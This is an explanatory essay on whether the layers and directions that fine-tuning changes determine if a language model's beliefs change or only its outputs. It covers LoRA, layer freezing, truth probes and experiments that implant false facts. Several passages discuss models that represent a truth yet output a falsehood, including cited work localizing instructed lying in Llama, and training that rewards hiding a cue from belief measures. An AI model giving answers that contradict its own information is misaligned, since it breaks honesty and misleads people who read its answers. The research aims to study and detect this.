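# Whether the location of fine-tuning updates decides if a model's beliefs change or only its outputs

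## Beliefs, answers and the parts of a language model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a chosen body of text, after the long general training that gave the model most of its abilities. Developers use it to change a model's manner, teach it a task, or make it state something new. For example, cakes are usually baked at about 350°F, and an ordinary language model gives that figure when asked. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 40,000 generated documents written as though the standard temperature were 450°F, and the model then gave 450°F.

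That answer alone doesn't show which of two changes the training made. The training may have changed what the model represents about baking, so that the model now uses 450°F in whatever it computes about ovens and recipes. Or the model may still represent 350°F as correct but output 450°F anyway.

The difference matters for honesty. A model that outputs 450°F because it represents that temperature as correct is just mistaken, but one that represents 350°F as correct and still outputs 450°F contradicts its own information. Anyone who infers what the second model represents from its answers will be wrong.

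One proposal is that whether fine-tuning changes a model's beliefs or only its outputs depends on where in the network it changes the weights. To assess this, we need to know what the parts of the network do and what it would take for a model to believe something about cakes.

### From text to answer

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text "The usual oven temperature for a cake is", a good model puts most of its probability on tokens that lead to "350°F" and almost none on "Tuesday". To produce a longer text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

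Each token enters the network as an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that passes through a stack of layers. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, and its vectors have 8,192 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how the vector at the word "is" comes to hold anything about cakes. The feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to restore the original length.

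Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each computes something and adds it. If h(l) is the vector at some position on entry to layer l, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Applied across all the layers, the equation gives a final vector equal to the original embedding plus the output of every block. What an early block adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later block adds something that cancels it. Because the vector has thousands of dimensions, different blocks can write into different subspaces (sets of directions within the space) without changing one another's contributions.

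After the last layer, the model converts only the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Anything the network has computed about cakes at earlier positions affects the answer only if it reaches that vector.

### How training changes the weights

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token from the opening of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over a vast amount of text produces a base model, which continues documents fluently. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues; in preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers; in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers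 and training reinforces those that score well. Slocum and colleagues started with a model that was already an assistant and trained it further on their cake documents.

In full fine-tuning every weight may change, so the update contains as many numbers as the model itself. That is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has become a standard one. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the matrix in use becomes

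W + BA

The rank r is small. Multiplying an input vector x by A gives r numbers, each measuring how far x points along a particular direction. B multiplies each number by an output direction and adds the results. The update can therefore depend on at most r directions of the input and change the output along at most r directions. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old model. The product BA is scaled by a fixed constant divided by r.

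One feed-forward matrix in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 connects the 8,192-wide stream to an inner layer 28,672 wide, so it has 8,192 × 28,672 = 234,881,024 weights. At rank 64, the setting Slocum and colleagues normally used, LoRA instead trains 64 × (8,192 + 28,672) = 2,359,296 numbers, about 1 per cent as many. At rank 1 it trains 36,864. Despite these small counts, the product BA has the same shape as W and can alter every one of its 235 million entries, but its low rank means it can't alter them independently.

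LoRA also lets an experimenter choose where training happens, because the adapters can be attached to any subset of the weight matrices. Hu and colleagues put them only on attention matrices and left the feed-forward blocks unchanged. Training adapters on every matrix at full rank is roughly equivalent to full fine-tuning.

### Four tests of belief

A model believes a proposition, in the operational sense, if it treats the proposition as true across several tests. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth with three tests: how widely a model applies a claim, how well the claim survives pressure, and whether the model's internal states represent it like a known truth. A fourth test measures which answer the model favours.

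The internal test uses a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations (the vectors it computes while producing an answer) to separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on the final-token vectors at layer 35 of 80, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then applied it to claims about the implanted fact and counted the implant as a success if the probe classified the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false. A probe may classify statements correctly by tracking how coherent or likely they are rather than whether they are true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this concern about its own probes.

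An experimenter can measure answer preference without access to the model's activations. The experimenter chooses two competing answers and takes the difference between their log-probabilities, log P(450°F) − log P(350°F). If the model gives 450°F a probability of 0.6 and 350°F a probability of 0.3, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms, in favour of 450°F. A generated answer shows only which option won. The difference also shows the margin, so it distinguishes a claim that lost narrowly from one whose probability has fallen almost to zero.

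In indirect tasks, the experimenter never asks about the temperature. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A model that has only learned to recite a sentence about cakes would not necessarily apply the temperature in that sentence to these tasks.

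The remaining test is whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. In one version, the prompt tells the model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and instructs it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argues against the claim over four turns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use a simpler challenge, in which the user asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative sources disagree. They count the conversations in which the model still asserts the claim at the end.

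A single test is not enough, because a model can pass some of these tests and fail others. When Slocum and colleagues instructed a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it did well on open questions and multiple choice, but badly when it was also instructed to scrutinise its own reasoning. Fine-tuning can also produce mixed results. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. In free text, the model then gave answers about as wrong as those it had trained on, but in multiple choice it still put more probability on the true answer. The truth probe became less able to separate the trained falsehoods from the truth as the training answers became more wrong.

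Training can also make a test of belief less reliable. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model to treat any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. The model sometimes cited the tag, so they rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. A response that asserts the fact and leaves out the tag is then weak evidence of belief, because training rewarded exactly that behaviour. They therefore added an internal measure, which translated activations from the middle layers into vocabulary and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. They still warn that optimising against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

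### What philosophers ask of a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a system's internals matter to whether it has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that for language models they do. The usual ways of inferring a person's beliefs from behaviour work poorly on a model. For example, paying people for accurate forecasts can reveal what they believe, but a model cannot receive money and there is no reason to think it would care about it. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and set four standards for calling it belief-like.

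- Accuracy: on settled questions where the model ought to be right, the beliefs one decodes from the representation should mostly be true.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs should respect logic and survive rewording. If "cakes bake at 350°F" comes out true, its negation should come out false.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for cakes, cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. To check, one alters the representation and looks at what happens to the answers. Push "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, and advice about what to carry in the rain should get worse.

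All four come in degrees, and none is enough alone. Accuracy is the easiest to satisfy by accident, because in any practical test set the true statements also share other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe.

The rival tradition goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The system needs no internal marker of truth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this standard for language models but says it is awkward to apply to them, because a change of context easily shifts what a model seems to believe, and a model readily starts playing a role when given a description of a situation.

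How well does the stance do in practice? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put it to a quantitative test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, predicting the results of social science experiments) and asked about every case in 16 ways, from stating a probability to taking a bet. They then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision j, their equation is

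logit P(yes) = α(j) + β(j) · logit(z)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. They inferred z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models the predictions put outcomes in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would manage 50; weaker models did much less well. That is good evidence that talk of belief earns its keep for strong models. But the beliefs in question concerned uncertain cases described in the prompt, and Smolin and Wilder did not train any model to contradict what it had previously learned. A fine-tuned model is just where one might expect a single number to stop being enough.

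The two views differ on a model whose every response fits 450°F while a probe still reads 350°F. By Dennett's standard, the model believes 450°F. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also require asking whether the 350°F representation affects what the model does. If altering it changes no output, it looks like a leftover, and calling it the model's real belief would be a mistake. If it affects answers when the model is challenged or given some distant task, it is much more than a leftover. It is therefore worth running all four tests and recording any conflicting results instead of letting one test overrule the rest.

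### What "where" can mean

In the strict sense, the location of an update is where it changes the model's weights. It has three parts, which can vary independently: depth (which layers change), module (attention or feed-forward) and subspace (how many directions the change uses, and which). For example, a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward matrices of an 80-layer model can change all 80 layers while using only one direction in each matrix. Full fine-tuning of the top two layers can use every direction in the matrices of those layers, but leaves the other layers unchanged.

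Fine-tuning can change activations in layers whose weights it did not change. Altering the weights of layer 10 alters what that layer adds to the residual stream, which changes the input to layer 11 and every layer above it. The largest difference between the old and new models' activations may therefore appear far from any weight that training changed.

The location of a change can also mean its token position. The same matrices process every token in a text, so a weight change has no position, but its effect can have one if it reaches the answer through the vectors at some words and not others. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a given text. He distinguished a model's representation of authorship, the information present in its activations, from its readout, the computation that turns this information into an answer. Post-training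 changed the answers. In two models, Laubrock traced this change to weights in the early layers by model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one training checkpoint to the upper layers of another. He also used activation patching, which swaps internal states between checkpoints. From the middle of the network upwards, the states at the question and answer cue, which come after the text, carried the change across, while the states at the text itself did not. The changed weights were therefore in the early layers, but their effect was carried at positions late in the prompt. Finding that the early layers changed does not establish that the model's representation of the text changed, which takes a separate experiment.

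### The location thesis

These distinctions make it possible to state the proposal about cakes precisely, as a claim about the depth of the weight change.

1. A model stores its facts in its early and middle layers.
2. Its late layers turn what the earlier layers have retrieved into words.
3. So an update to the late layers changes only the model's words, while an update to earlier layers changes its beliefs.

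The best-known support for the claim about storage comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, on prompts such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. They then reran it with noise added to the subject's name to disrupt the answer, and restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 statements, the noise cut the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward blocks mattered far more than attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall what the model has memorised about a subject, and that attention in higher layers copies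 the result to the last position. Because these feed-forward blocks are in the middle layers, the word "early" in the thesis goes somewhat beyond the finding. The experiment also locates only the activations that carry a fact during recall. Meng and colleagues further hypothesised that the weights in the same place store the fact, and tested this by editing those weights.

The natural source for the claim about wording is *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024). Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the resulting damage and further measurements to propose four stages. The first layers assemble tokens into words and names. The next layers build up features of the subject, while the next-token prediction read directly off the residual stream gets barely any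 closer to the model's final prediction. From about the halfway point, the network converts features into candidate tokens, and the last layers sharpen the choice. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and add that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that the four stages describe average behaviour, so a particular process such as factual recall may differ.

Even if both claims hold, the conclusion also depends on an assumption about what training does with the weights it may change. Late layers would have to control only wording, so that no amount of training there could produce a new belief. And training with access to the earlier layers would have to rewrite the stored fact, when it could instead leave the fact in place and add a computation that bypasses it.

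The four tests can be used to check the thesis on the cake model. If training on the 450°F documents updates only the late layers, the model should answer 450°F when someone asks about cakes, but revert to 350°F when it writes the oven code or when someone persistently disputes its answer. If training on the same documents updates the earlier layers, the results of all four tests should change together. The documents themselves might instead make the difference. Experiments could separate these explanations by training different layers on the same documents, then the same layers on different documents.

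## What the position of an update can and cannot guarantee

Some of what the location thesis asserts can be checked without training anything, because it follows from the order in which a transformer computes.

### Freezing the lower layers

Suppose a developer trains only layers k and above and freezes everything below them. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, lists freezing the lower layers among the common rules of thumb for fine-tuning. Now give the old and new models the same text. Their embeddings match. Layer 1 applies the same weights to the same vectors and produces the same output, layer 2 starts from that output, and so on upwards. Attention doesn't break the chain, because the attention block in a given layer reads only the vectors that enter that layer, never anything from higher up. So at every token

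h_new(l) = h_old(l) for every layer l up to and including k

where h(l) is again the vector on entry to layer l. A truth probe on these vectors must give the same reading before and after training. Fitting a fresh probe to the new model changes nothing, since the numbers it learns from are the same.

Slocum and colleagues' probe read layer 35. If they had trained only layers 40 to 80 on the cake documents, the probe would have classified the 350°F and 450°F statements exactly as before, whatever the documents contained. This result would follow from the choice of layers, so it would not show that the model's belief in 350°F had survived the training.

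*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) tuned only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B to make it answer in the language of the question. It then compared the model's middle-layer vectors for the same prompts in English and other languages, found the similarities unchanged, and called this "direct empirical evidence of invariance". Because the middle layers were frozen and the prompts were the same, these similarities could not have changed, so the comparison only confirms that the code froze the right layers.

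Engineers rely on the guarantee to save computation. *Egeria* (2022) and *AutoFreeze* (2021) describe training systems that store the outputs of frozen layers and reuse them instead of recomputing them. But the stored outputs are valid only for identical inputs. Engineers often crop, flip or recolour images before training on them, and *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes a severe loss of accuracy when the stored outputs come only from the unaltered images.

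Many smaller language models are an exception because they use a single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the bottom and to turn the final vector into probabilities at the top. Training the output matrix of such a model also changes what enters layer 1, so the guarantee fails. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters as examples. Llama 3 keeps the two matrices separate.

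### A model small enough to check by hand

The guarantee concerns activations. To see how activations and answers can come apart, imagine a model whose middle layers hold just two numbers about the Eiffel Tower: h = (1, 0) stands for Paris and h = (0, 1) for Rome. Before fine-tuning, h = (1, 0). The model uses h to answer two questions, which city the tower is in and what language people speak there, and for both it computes the same score:

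s = h · (1, −1) = (1 × 1) + (0 × −1) = 1

A positive score produces "Paris" or "French", and a negative score produces "Rome" or "Italian". A probe on the middle state computes the same product, so its output is Paris. The following three updates all make the model answer "Rome" to the city question.

Update A changes early weights so that h becomes (0, 1). The score is now −1 for both questions. Both answers flip, and so does the probe's output.

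Update B changes late weights, replacing (1, −1) with (−1, 1) only in the computation for the city question. The city score becomes −1 while the language score stays at 1. The model therefore places the tower in Rome but gives French as the local language, and the probe still reads Paris.

Update C requires one more component. Suppose the model already has a later step that can reverse an answer, controlled by a flag f:

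s = (1 − 2f) × [h · (1, −1)]

Normally f = 0 and the step does nothing. Update C changes early weights so that the city question's tokens set f to 1. The score becomes (1 − 2) × 1 = −1 and the model answers "Rome", although h is still (1, 0). If the language question's tokens also set f to 1, both answers flip.

| Update | Weights changed | City | Language | Probe on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | Paris | French | Paris |
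| A | early | Rome | Italian | Rome |
| B | late | Rome | French | Paris |
| C, city question sets the flag | early | Rome | French | Paris |
| C, both questions set the flag | early | Rome | Italian | Paris |

Update C is a counterexample to the location thesis because it changes early weights but alters only what the model reports. Laubrock's authorship judgements are a real example of this, in which early weights changed the readout. The table also shows that an experimenter who sees only the answers can't tell Update A from Update C when both questions set the flag.

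Real models may contain something like the reversing step. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, instructed the 80-layer model LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie about easy true-or-false statements. They trained truth probes on its attention heads under an honest prompt and applied them under a lying prompt. Up to about layer 23, many of the probes still worked, with accuracy reaching 90 per cent. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10 per cent, because the directions that separated true from false under the two prompts had become nearly opposite. Copying attention activations in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run raised the share of correct answers from 2 to 63 per cent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result. If so, to make the model give false answers, fine-tuning would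 only have to trigger the negation when there is no instruction to lie.

The reversal in Llama happens in the first third of the network, far below the layers that supposedly handle wording. In the toy model, h and the flag stay separate, so the reversal does not affect a probe on h, but in Llama a probe above layer 23 could pick up the reversed value. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple factuality probe flipped in this way when Gemma 3 27B was told that it was "opposite day" and given two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general factual questions dropped from 99 to 11.8 per cent, although no weights had changed. A flipped probe after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to establish an update like A.

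### Late changes that reach every answer

Late updates can also have broader effects than the thesis implies. Suppose a model uses one shared late step to answer every question that depends on the Eiffel Tower's location, and training changes that step to give Rome instead of Paris. The model would then say that the tower is in Rome, that the locals speak Italian, and that the nearest river is the Tiber, even though a probe on the frozen middle layers would still decode Paris.

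The state (1, 0) was labeled "Paris" because of how the old model used it. In the new model, everything downstream treats (1, 0) as Rome, and moving h to (0, 1) would make the answers fit Paris. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, the probe's labels are out of date, so it would be odd to say that the new model really believes the tower is in Paris.

How far a real change to a fact in the late layers spreads depends on which later computations use that fact. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which require the model to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly and they could decode both entities from its activations, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 8 on average and the final one at layer 17. Suppose fine-tuning gave the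 song a new performer, but only from layer 35 upwards. The layers that look up spouses would already have run, so training would have to teach the late layers the new performer's spouse separately, along with every other consequence of the change.

The order of lookups also seems to explain many ordinary failures. Biran and colleagues took queries that models had answered wrongly despite giving each of the two facts correctly when asked separately. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and let the computation continue. With the best choice of layers, this corrected up to 66 per cent of the answers.

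A model's failure to combine a newly trained fact with others is not reliable evidence that training put the fact too late in the network, because the failure can also result from how the model learned the fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. They trained the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, so that the model could find the spouse before the birthplace. The model still performed close to chance when it had to name the birthplace of someone's spouse immediately. In their other experiments, models did combine two facts when both had appeared in the same training document, or when one came from pretraining.

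### Generated text re-enters at the first layer

Models in the same study answered the combined questions well when they could write out the intermediate step. Writing it out helps because each generated token becomes input for the next pass, which starts at layer 1. In an ordinary transformer, this is the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) proposes an architecture with a direct route, in which the computation at each new token can use the high-level states of earlier tokens.

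Through this route, a late update can change activations in the frozen middle layers without changing their weights. After Update B, the toy model answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the user then asks what language people speak there, the lower layers process a conversation that contains the word "Rome", and the middle-layer activations at the new tokens may shift towards Italian.

The guarantee still holds here, so if an experimenter pastes the same conversation into the old model, its activations up to layer k will match the new model's exactly. Any difference in those layers between the two models' own conversations must therefore come from the text.

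Text alone can greatly change a model's internal representations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant makes spiritual claims about chakras. Their factuality probe, which they had trained to withstand the opposite-day prompt, still flipped on questions about chakras. In the layer-by-layer analysis, such changes appeared from about a third of the way up the network. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flip as role-playing rather than a change in what the model knows.

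A model's own mistakes have a similar influence. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors as the share of errors in their own history rises, and that larger models are still susceptible. Recognising the error doesn't always help. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B did much worse on a number puzzle when its context contained a wrong draft, even after it correctly judged the draft to be wrong, though Nemotron models partly recovered.

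When a fine-tuned model maintains a false claim through several turns of argument, it may be doing so partly because of its first answer. Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes that influence, as long as the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

### Surgical fine-tuning

Experiments support the idea that different depths suit different kinds of change, but much of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took classifiers trained on one set of images and adapted them to a changed set using a small number of labelled examples. They tuned one block of layers at a time, froze the rest, and compared the result with tuning all the layers.

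The experiments covered three kinds of shift. Input-level shifts corrupted the images, for example with blur or noise, but did not change the labels. Feature-level shifts kept the categories but changed what they contained, so "vegetables" covered different vegetables. Output-level shifts changed how features relate to labels. In CIFAR-Flip, for instance, each label y from 0 to 9 became 9 − y.

| Shift | Dataset | Best part to tune | Accuracy, that part only (%) | Accuracy, all layers (%) |
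|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CIFAR-C | first block | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| Input | ImageNet-C | first block | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Feature | Living-17 | middle block | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Feature | Entity-30 | middle block | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Output | CIFAR-Flip | last layer | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Output | Waterbirds | last layer | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| Output | CelebA | last layer | 86.2 | 82.2 |

Lee and colleagues also proved a version of the pattern for a two-layer network, v · φ(Bx), where φ sets negative numbers to zero. If a corruption turns every input x into Ax, and A is invertible, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes it exactly, but tuning v may not be enough. For example, if A reverses the sign of inputs that used to make every hidden unit positive, φ outputs only zeros, and no choice of v can recover the original outputs. If instead every label y becomes ty, multiplying v by t corrects the outputs. Tuning B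 may fail in this case, because if t = −1 and every entry of v is positive, the network can't produce a negative output whatever B is.

The benefit of tuning a single block depends on having little data, and Lee and colleagues expect tuning more layers to help when data is plentiful. The benefit was also smaller in transformers trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser. On satellite images, the larger of their two vision transformers scored 52.9 per cent when all layers were tuned and 52.4 per cent when only the last three blocks were.

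A language model's choice of answer language is a parallel case. Tamo and colleagues gave a Qwen model instructions in English and multiple-choice questions in another language, and it answered in the right language 8 per cent of the time. Tuning only the last two layers raised this to 99.6 per cent, almost the same as tuning every layer.

These experiments show that late layers can be a good place to make an output-level change. The location thesis is true only if every change made in late layers is an output-level change. The location of a repair reveals little about the fault, as one of Lee and colleagues' experiments illustrates. They damaged the last layer of a classifier with noise and then tuned different parts to compensate. Tuning the last layer restored accuracy to 91.8 per cent, and tuning the block before it restored it to 92.0 per cent.

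Lee and colleagues also knew in advance whether each dataset contained a shift in pixels, category members or labels. But a document stating that cakes bake at 450°F isn't marked as a change to beliefs or to outputs.

Finally, a classifier uses what it represents only to choose a label. After training on CIFAR-Flip, it labels a picture of a cat "frog". It may have learned to represent cats as frogs, or it may have learned to use "frog" as the label for cats, and its accuracy would be the same either way. A language model can answer a second question about the same fact, as the toy model did when it answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that people there speak French.

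## Where fine-tuning changes the weights, and how LoRA differs from full fine-tuning

Developers usually let fine-tuning change every layer, either directly or through LoRA adapters, and the training determines how much each layer changes. If the location of those changes decided whether a model's beliefs had changed or only its outputs, we could tell which had happened by comparing its weights before and after fine-tuning.

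### Change grows towards the output

Studies usually find that fine-tuning changes later layers most. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and parsing grammar. They recorded activation vectors for 5,000 tokens in the original and fine-tuned models, calculated how similar the vectors were to one another within each model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that training left the relations between the vectors intact. For the sentence task, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The question-answering model diverged from the original after layer 7, and the parser at layer 4 or 5.

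After fine-tuning, probes could still recover most grammatical information from the models' activations. Earlier studies had found that models fine-tuned on such tasks often ignore grammar and rely on shortcuts, so these models may not have used the information in their answers even though they still represented it.

Merchant and colleagues noted that upper layers may change more in fine-tuning simply because they receive larger gradients. The gradient measures how the error depends on each weight. Training calculates it backwards from the output, and it often shrinks on the way to the lower layers.

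Billa tested this explanation in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa compared the model's vectors for the same 290 texts before and after fine-tuning, measuring the distance between them at seven depths after rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible. In 189 of the 190 runs that used standard training methods, a straight line fitted to the seven distances had a positive slope, meaning that the change tended to grow towards the output.

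Some of those methods favoured the top layers by design. Billa froze the bottom half of the layers in 38 of the 190 runs. In another 38, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell by 5 per cent with each layer down. But the pattern also held when every layer had the same learning rate.

To remove the effect of gradient size, Billa rescaled the update after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion:

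‖ΔW(l)‖ / ‖W(l)‖ = 0.001 for every layer l

Here ‖W(l)‖ is the size of the weights in layer l (the square root of the sum of their squares), and ΔW(l) is the change in that step. The rescaling preserved the direction of each layer's change. If larger gradients fully explained the slope, the rescaling should remove it.

It disappeared in some models but not in others. The table gives the slopes for four small models trained on ordinary next-token prediction. In a sequential model, the feed-forward block reads the output of the attention block in the same layer, while in a parallel model both blocks read the same vector.

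| Model | Blocks | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |

The contrast between the two designs did not hold in larger models. With equal steps, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B. The slope also depended on the training objective. It vanished or reversed in six of eight cases when Billa trained the small models to give two versions of the same text similar vectors.

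Gradient size therefore explains part of the pattern, and Billa attributes the rest to structure inside the models. But accumulation in the residual stream may also contribute, because it can make activations change more and more with depth even if every layer's weights change equally.

Measurements of the weights themselves show a smaller difference between early and late layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the attention matrices (the only ones they measured) changed by about 0.05 in the early layers and just over 0.10 in the last, so the changes were not confined to the top layers. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, found substantial changes to attention matrices in the lower layers when they trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics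 with ordinary LoRA.

The amount of change is also a poor guide to its effect. Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between base models and their fine-tuned versions. In OLMo 2 13B, the last layers had changed the most, but swapping the last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by only 0.2 percentage points. Swapping the first fifth lowered it by 0.1 points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the new knowledge is mainly in the middle layers, but differences this small are weak evidence for this.

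### Conflicting advice on which layers to train

Researchers have also trained selected layers and compared the results, and their recommendations contradict one another.

Zhang and colleagues advise limiting changes to a model's lower layers during fine-tuning. When they trained only the two lowest layers of a Llama model on mathematics, its MMLU score fell from 43.95 to 40.37 per cent, and its score on simple arithmetic problems stayed at 3.29. When they trained only the top two layers, the MMLU score was 43.85 and the arithmetic score rose to 13.42. Their method, L2-LoRA, therefore penalises changes to lower layers more heavily.

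Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, recommend the opposite. They continued pretraining Qwen3-0.6B on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. Training only the lower half of the layers gave 29.4 per cent on C-Eval, a Chinese exam. Training every layer gave 26.6 per cent, and training only the upper half gave 25.4.

Zhao and colleagues favour fine-tuning the middle layers. They divided each model's layers into five equal segments, put LoRA adapters in some or all of them, and tested the models on school mathematics problems. OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5 per cent with adapters only in the second segment from the bottom, but 28 per cent with adapters in every layer. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 30 per cent with adapters in the middle three segments, 27 per cent with adapters in all five, and 22 per cent with adapters only in the lowest.

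Billa's smaller experiment on adapters points to a fourth answer, which is to put them in every layer. Billa compared adapters in the layers that had changed most, in random layers, and in all layers, keeping the number of trainable weights constant. The experiment used BERT and Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Adapters in all layers had the lowest or joint-lowest error in all six comparisons. On BERT's original pretraining task, adapters in the layers that had changed most did worse than adapters in random layers.

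Differences in models and training data may explain some of this conflict, since adapting to a large body of Chinese text differs from learning to solve sums. Some of the results are also weak. C-Eval questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and all of Wu and colleagues' averages lie between 25 and 30. On MMLU, which also has four options and is Zhang and colleagues' main test of retained knowledge, Llama 7B started at 29.8 per cent and dropped to 23.1 after ordinary LoRA training, compared with 28.3 after L2-LoRA.

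The location of forgetting is also disputed. Zhao and colleagues describe the top layers as its main site, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training those layers barely affected MMLU scores.

In that experiment, training low in the network appeared to damage knowledge and training high up did not, which is consistent with the location thesis. But the score would also fall if the altered lower layers garbled the question before the model could retrieve anything. An exam score also wouldn't reveal a specific new belief, since a model that had come to believe that cakes bake at 450°F might get one more question wrong, or none. All of these studies choose layers by their effect on task scores or training error, and the best layers for raising a mathematics score may not be the ones where training would change a belief.

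### Intruder dimensions

Depth is only one part of an update's location. Within a single matrix, LoRA and full fine-tuning also tend to change different directions. To see this, it helps to write a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

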